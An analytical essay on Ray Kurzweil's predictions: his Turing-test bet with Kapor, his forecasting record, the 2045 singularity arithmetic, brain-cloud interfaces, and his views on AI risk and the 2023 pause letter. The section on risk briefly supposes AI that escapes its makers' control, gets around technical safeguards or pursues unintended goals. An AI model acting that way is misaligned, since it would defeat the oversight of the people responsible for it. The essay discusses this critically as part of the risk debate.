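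Tests have supported Kapor's reasons only in part. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least useful for identifying a machine, probably because people have written so much about love and the wind on their faces. This weakens his claim that books leave out what matters. However, when Segersven tried an earlier version of the game with rock climbers, the model got the slang and the facts right but gave no convincing account of fear. The Finnish judges also did somewhat better when they relied on memories, tastes and feelings. They did worst when they judged by style, because many of them took colloquial Finnish for a sign of a human.

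It is also doubtful that passing the Turing test now means what Kurzweil said it would. He wrote in 2002 that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test without intelligence "at a fully human level". GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without a persona and 73% with one, though its knowledge was the same. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen said the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

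The bet was still publicly listed without an outcome in April 2026, and neither man appears to have conceded. Kurzweil has been careful about claiming victory. In 2014, when contest organisers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he tried it, found it lacking and published the transcript. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long run of dubious claims before a real pass. Others think he will probably win. Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, posed the question on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users later put the chance of a pass under the bet's terms at 85%.

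### His record as a forecaster

Kurzweil often supports the 2029 date by citing his record of past predictions. In a 2010 essay, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and rated 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that the prediction came true a year or two late. The first two groups total 127 out of 147, the 86% he usually quotes.

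The percentage depends heavily on the scoring rules. With Kurzweil's verdicts unchanged, it falls to 78% if only the entirely correct predictions count and rises to 98% if the partially correct ones get full credit. Other scorers reached different verdicts. In 2012 Alex Knapp of *Forbes* checked a dozen of the predictions for 2009 and judged them mostly inaccurate. One was that people would create the majority of text by speaking to a computer. Dictation software was on sale in 2009, so a scorer could give Kurzweil some credit for predicting the technology, but the prediction as worded was wrong because nearly everyone was still typing.

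To avoid relying on Kurzweil or his critics for the scoring, the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on a five-step scale from true to false. Their grades for the 2009 predictions were fairly evenly split. For the 2019 predictions, which Armstrong reported on in 2020, more than half the grades were "false". The clear misses included a predicted life expectancy of over a hundred years.

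Armstrong's figures are more trustworthy than Kurzweil's because the graders had no stake in the result, though they too had to interpret loose wording. The figures also suggest that Kurzweil's forecasts get worse the further ahead he looks, and his forecast for 2029 comes from the same book and looks ten years further ahead. These percentages don't give the probability that he is right about 2029, because most of the predictions concerned gadgets, business or medicine, and AI has advanced much faster since 2019 than many of the things he got wrong.

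### The forecast in 2026

In June 2026 Kurzweil said that AGI was close but not here. Most AI researchers once considered his 2029 date far too early, but it is now an ordinary forecast among people who run AI companies. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in May that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). This was his own estimate, not the company's, but it adds some support to Kurzweil's date because he led the kind of research that would have to produce AGI. He also told Axios that he had chosen provocative words to make governments and economists take the subject more seriously, which weakens that support.

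Marcus was still predicting in 2024 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. In 2022, after Elon Musk gave 2029 as his own date, Marcus offered to bet against it and, as a test, listed tasks that an AGI should be able to do. Other experts raised the pool to $500,000, and Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet beside Kapor's (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Musk did not respond. One of the tasks was to turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI systems now write new proofs together with checkable versions, so that task no longer looks out of reach.

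AI has also begun to speed up its own development. Hassabis said in the May interview that coding agents were making engineers much more productive, which he called "soft self-improvement", though Axios noted that the systems were not yet improving on their own. Faster research makes an early date more plausible, but Kurzweil's targets are not equally likely. His standard for AGI, expert ability in every field, is much stricter than the convincing conversation needed to win his bet with Kapor, so he could win the bet in 2029 and still be wrong about AGI.

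## The forecast of a singularity by 2045 and his view of AI's dangers

Kurzweil expects the singularity in 2045, with a gain in intelligence so large that nobody today can picture the result. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as in division by zero. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he explains that he uses the word as a metaphor, since exponential growth never becomes infinite.

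Two earlier writers had described something different. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any human could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, quotes his warning that people would benefit only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He was mainly concerned with prediction, and argued that people can no longer foresee how history will go once minds greater than ours exist.

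Kurzweil's version of the singularity draws on both Good's scenario of self-improving machines and the idea that humans will merge with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* and the questions and answers he published with it, Kurzweil described machines redesigning themselves faster and faster until unenhanced humans could not follow. By 2024 he was putting more weight on the merger. In a podcast that October, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him whether self-improving AI would cause a sudden explosion. Kurzweil said no, because progress would be exponential and would only feel sudden towards the end. His emphasis on the merger helps to explain his optimism, since he expects people to improve along with the machines rather than be left behind as in Good's scenario.

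### What changed between the two books

| | *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | By the end of the 2020s | By 2029 |
| Nanotechnology | Matures in the 2020s | Matures during the 2030s |
| Link to the brain | Tiny robots in the bloodstream; the machine part of our intelligence predominates in the 2030s | The neocortex connects to the cloud in the 2030s; the machine part has thousands of times the capacity of the biological part |
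| By 2045 | One year's new machine intelligence is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005 | People have extended their minds "many millions-fold" |

Kurzweil bases his plan for the merger on his theory that the neocortex is a hierarchy whose higher layers handle more abstract patterns. If he is right, extra layers should make more abstract thought possible. He proposes to simulate these layers of neurons in remote data centres and connect them to the top of the biological hierarchy. In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, he said people would not know whether an answer had come from their own brain or from the AI attached to it.

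Kurzweil pushed back his forecast for nanotechnology by about a decade between the books, but he still predicts a singularity by 2045. In 2005 he expected tabletop machines to make almost any product from cheap raw materials in the 2020s. Nobody has built one, and only three years of the decade remain.

Kurzweil's forecast of how much the merger will multiply human intelligence has also shrunk, by a factor of up to a thousand, while the date has stayed the same, and he does not seem to have explained why. In 2017 he said that people would "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes this forecast and criticises his exponential argument. In 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he said "many millions fold", and in Barcelona he said a million-fold. The figures in his two books need not conflict, because the 2005 figure compares a year's output of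 computers with everyone's brains and the 2024 figure compares an enhanced person with an unenhanced one.

### Where the date comes from

AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation in the 2005 book. Kurzweil put the combined capacity of all human brains at about 10²⁶ operations a second, which is ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations a second by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend at least $10¹² a year on computing. One year's new machines would then provide:

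(10¹² / 10³) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ operations per second

That is a billion times the human total. AI Impacts could not see why a billion should be the threshold. By Kurzweil's reckoning, the machines built each year in the early 2030s would already match all of humanity, and he gives no clear reason why that would be less of a turning point.

His newer figures also make the calculation hard to defend. In October 2024 he said that a current Nvidia chip performed half a trillion calculations a second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. His 2024 book puts the doubling time at about 16 months. At that rate, getting from 5 × 10¹⁴ to 10²⁶ takes about 37.5 doublings, or 50 years, which means reaching it in about 2074. On the same measure, a millionfold gain would arrive around 2061.

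The gap arises because in 2005 he thought computing power per dollar was doubling about once a year and that the doubling would speed up. Doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 262,000, but he reports that it grew by a factor of about 11,200.

Kurzweil could reply, as he often does, that better software multiplies the effect of better hardware. To keep the 2045 date, software would have to make up a factor of nearly four million for the billionfold gain, or nearly four thousand for the millionfold one. AI software has improved fast enough that this is not absurd. But the 2005 calculation was supposed to follow from a long, well-measured hardware trend, and the date now depends on a much shorter record of software progress.

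### Will the growth continue, and will it matter?

The physicist Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has chosen the wrong curve. Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth which looks exponential always turns out to follow an S-curve, rising steeply and then levelling off at a ceiling *M*:

*f*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *r* is the initial growth rate and *t*₀ is the time at which the quantity reaches half its ceiling. The early part of the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. When a quantity has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it seemed to be following, a gap that is easy to miss in rough data. But it can grow only another tenfold. Modis estimated that about a tenfold increase remained from the point where Kurzweil expected the curve to shoot upwards.

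Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but expects a new technology to take over each time. He also accepts that there is a final limit, but estimates that a two-pound computer could in principle reach 10⁴² operations a second, 10¹⁶ times the capacity of all human brains. If that is even roughly right, the limit is too far away to affect a forecast for 2045. Modis has good reason to say that the growth must end, but a general rule about S-curves is not enough to predict when.

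Modis also proposed a test, claiming that exponential change implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century, which plainly did not happen. But the test overstates Kurzweil's prediction. Kurzweil held that the rate of progress doubles every decade and that the twentieth century amounted to about 20 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. By 2025 the rate would have been 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as high, so that year should have brought less than a third as much progress as the twentieth century.

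Modis makes a better point in *The Singularity Myth*, where he faults Kurzweil for neglecting precise definitions and estimates of uncertainty. A good example is that Kurzweil's predicted gain can shrink from a billion to a million without changing the date of the singularity.

Even if the growth continues, its effect on people's lives may be modest. The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005, describing its thesis as a "fundamental, and almost instantaneous, change in what it means to be human". He saw little need to change the review when he republished it as *Singularity review repost* (2012), during an argument on his blog about technological progress. An economist might be doubtful because Kurzweil's own charts show that computing power per dollar has grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, while American incomes, adjusted for inflation, have grown only about tenfold in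 a century. As computing gets cheaper, land, energy, laboratory work and people's time become the bottlenecks.

Kurzweil answers that everything of value will eventually become information technology, because nanotechnology will turn cheap materials into products as easily as a computer copies a file. AI can relieve some of the bottlenecks without nanotechnology, for instance by doing office work. But cheap physical goods on the scale he describes depend on nanotechnology, the part of his schedule that has already slipped.

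### Connecting brains to the cloud

Today's brain implants mostly carry information out of the brain. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 16 million neurons in the human cortex, and lets paralysed people control a computer. In 2023 a team at Stanford University used implants to turn a paralysed woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute.

Kurzweil's plan requires sending much richer signals in the other direction, into the brain. Doctors can already send some signals in. Cochlear implants, for example, allow many deaf people to hear by stimulating the hearing nerve, whose signals the brain then interprets. Sending an idea into the upper neocortex would be far harder, because scientists do not know how its neurons represent ideas. Kurzweil acknowledged part of the problem in October 2024, when he said that operating a computer by thought is still unlike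 using one's own mind. Looking something up takes seconds, and he wants the answer to appear as quickly as a memory.

He expects nanobots to close the gap in the 2030s. They would travel through the capillaries, the smallest blood vessels, and communicate with nearby neurons. The neuroscientist David Linden has objected that the brain has too little room for them to move about. A robot the size of a blood cell would be more than a hundred times wider than the gaps between brain cells. Keeping the robots in the capillaries avoids that problem, but they would have to read and influence neurons through the vessel wall, and nobody has shown how. The nanoparticles that Subsense is testing on mice are a simpler attempt at the same thing.

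A working interface would still have to attract users. Diamandis told Kurzweil that only about 20% of people in his audiences say they would connect their brains to the cloud. Earlier in the conversation, Kurzweil had recalled that people once said they would not want to carry a phone every day, and Diamandis thought the two cases were similar. They may be right about how quickly attitudes change, but using the interface would mean letting robots into the brain, which is a bigger step than carrying a phone.

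The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a more basic objection, that people who enhance themselves could end their own lives without knowing it. In remarks quoted by Fortune in November 2026, she warned that even if microchips could support consciousness, a person who changed too much might cease to exist and be replaced by someone else.

In the same feature, Kurzweil said that humans created machine intelligence and that it is "a way of us expanding who we are". This is reasonable as a claim about humanity, but Schneider was asking about individuals, and a civilisation could expand while none of its original members survived. Kurzweil gives a more relevant answer in his books, where he treats a person as a pattern that persists while the matter in the body changes, and expects the merger to happen gradually. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks survival depends on keeping the same cells,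 but it is less convincing here because the merger would change the pattern too. If the machine part of a mind became a million times larger than the biological part, the original person might be a very small part of the result. Kurzweil can point out that adults also differ enormously from the infants they once were. Philosophers still dispute whether gradual change is enough for survival, and better engineering would not settle the question.

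### "Promise and peril"

Kurzweil has long acknowledged that the technologies he welcomes could cause a catastrophe. In 2005 he warned that a terrorist could already engineer a deadly virus that spread easily and stayed hidden for a long time, and that the means to do so were far more widespread than the means to build an atomic bomb. He also discussed self-replicating nanobots and hostile AI. In his 2024 book, he adds that if people fail to meet these challenges, "our very survival is in question".

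Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, responded to dangers like these by calling for relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. Kurzweil had given him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before its publication, and it alarmed him. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000, Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one important way. Building a bomb takes rare materials and large facilities, but a small group with the right knowledge might be able to release something that copies itself.

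Kurzweil accepts relinquishment only in a narrow form, such as designing nanotechnology that cannot replicate itself in the wild. He and Joy found some common ground in October 2005, when they wrote an article together in *The New York Times* condemning the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome and calling for a crash programme of defences against new viruses. But Kurzweil opposes any broad halt, arguing that it would deprive people of great benefits, require totalitarian control, drive the work underground and leave responsible scientists without the tools to defend everyone else.

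Biological weapons are a useful test of these claims. Most countries have joined the 1972 convention that bans them without becoming police states. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, as Kurzweil's argument about underground work would suggest. The ban also allowed medical and biological research to continue, so it is closer to his narrow relinquishment than to Joy's limits on knowledge.

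The largest AI models should be easier to police than biology, because training them takes huge data centres that are difficult to hide. That advantage will fade if Kurzweil is right about the falling price of computing. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 16 months, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $5.5 million in ten years. Enforcing a ban would then mean watching far more people, which would make his warning about totalitarian control more plausible.

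He is right that a halt also has drawbacks. Vinge made a related point in his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, saying that without a singularity humanity's chances of surviving the century might become "more dubious", because war and environmental threats would remain.

Kurzweil's case for faster defences is strongest in medicine. In 2005 he proposed a system that could sequence a new virus, design a treatment and quickly mass-produce it. The covid-19 pandemic showed the promise and limits of this idea. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after more than a million people had died worldwide. Testing and manufacturing took most of the time, and a deadlier virus would have done far more damage while people waited.

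His argument is much weaker for AI that its makers cannot control. Asked in 2005 what would protect people from a dangerous AI, he replied that it would have to be "a yet more intelligent AI". But someone would then have to make sure the second AI was safe. He also wrote in the book that no purely technical safeguard would work, because a greater intelligence would get around it. He hoped AI would grow out of human society and reflect its values, so he thought the best protection was to strengthen values such as liberty and tolerance. This assumes that an AI made by a decent society will absorb that society's values, which is uncertain.

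His recent remarks do not fill the gap. In Barcelona he said the risks of AI "must be taken seriously", including its use by superpowers to control people. But when the moderator asked whether humans might lose control of AI, he answered that information was becoming more positive and that more powerful tools always arrive to deal with new problems. He had earlier mentioned that models were making fewer factual errors, though an accurate AI can still pursue goals its makers never intended.

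### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, but Kurzweil refused. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), he wrote that its criterion was "too vague to be practical" and that those who paused could fall far behind companies or countries that did not. He also thought a pause would delay benefits in fields such as medicine and renewable energy, and that "more tailored" measures could address the signers' concerns, though he did not say what those measures were.

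The complaint about vagueness was fair, but the vagueness could be fixed. The European Union's AI Act later used a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in training to identify models that need extra scrutiny. Coordination is the harder problem. The letter's call for government action was meant to solve it, but one government cannot stop developers in another country.

Kurzweil has supported other statements on AI safety. He took part in the conference that produced the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), and the technology site GeekWire named him among their supporters. Under the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and AI that improves or copies itself should be under strict controls. He also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global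 priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The list of signatories gives his Google title, but he and the other Google employees on it signed as individuals. The statement contains no specific measures, so signing it was consistent with his rejection of the pause.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company spent the two weeks strengthening its systems and attacking them to find weaknesses. Its rival Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

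A company can therefore pause part of its work to deal with a safety problem, which is close to the tailored approach Kurzweil said he preferred. The pause is weaker evidence about his main objection, the danger of falling behind. Anthropic's response fits his view that rivals will not stop together, but a company loses far less ground in a two-week pause than in the six months the letter asked for.
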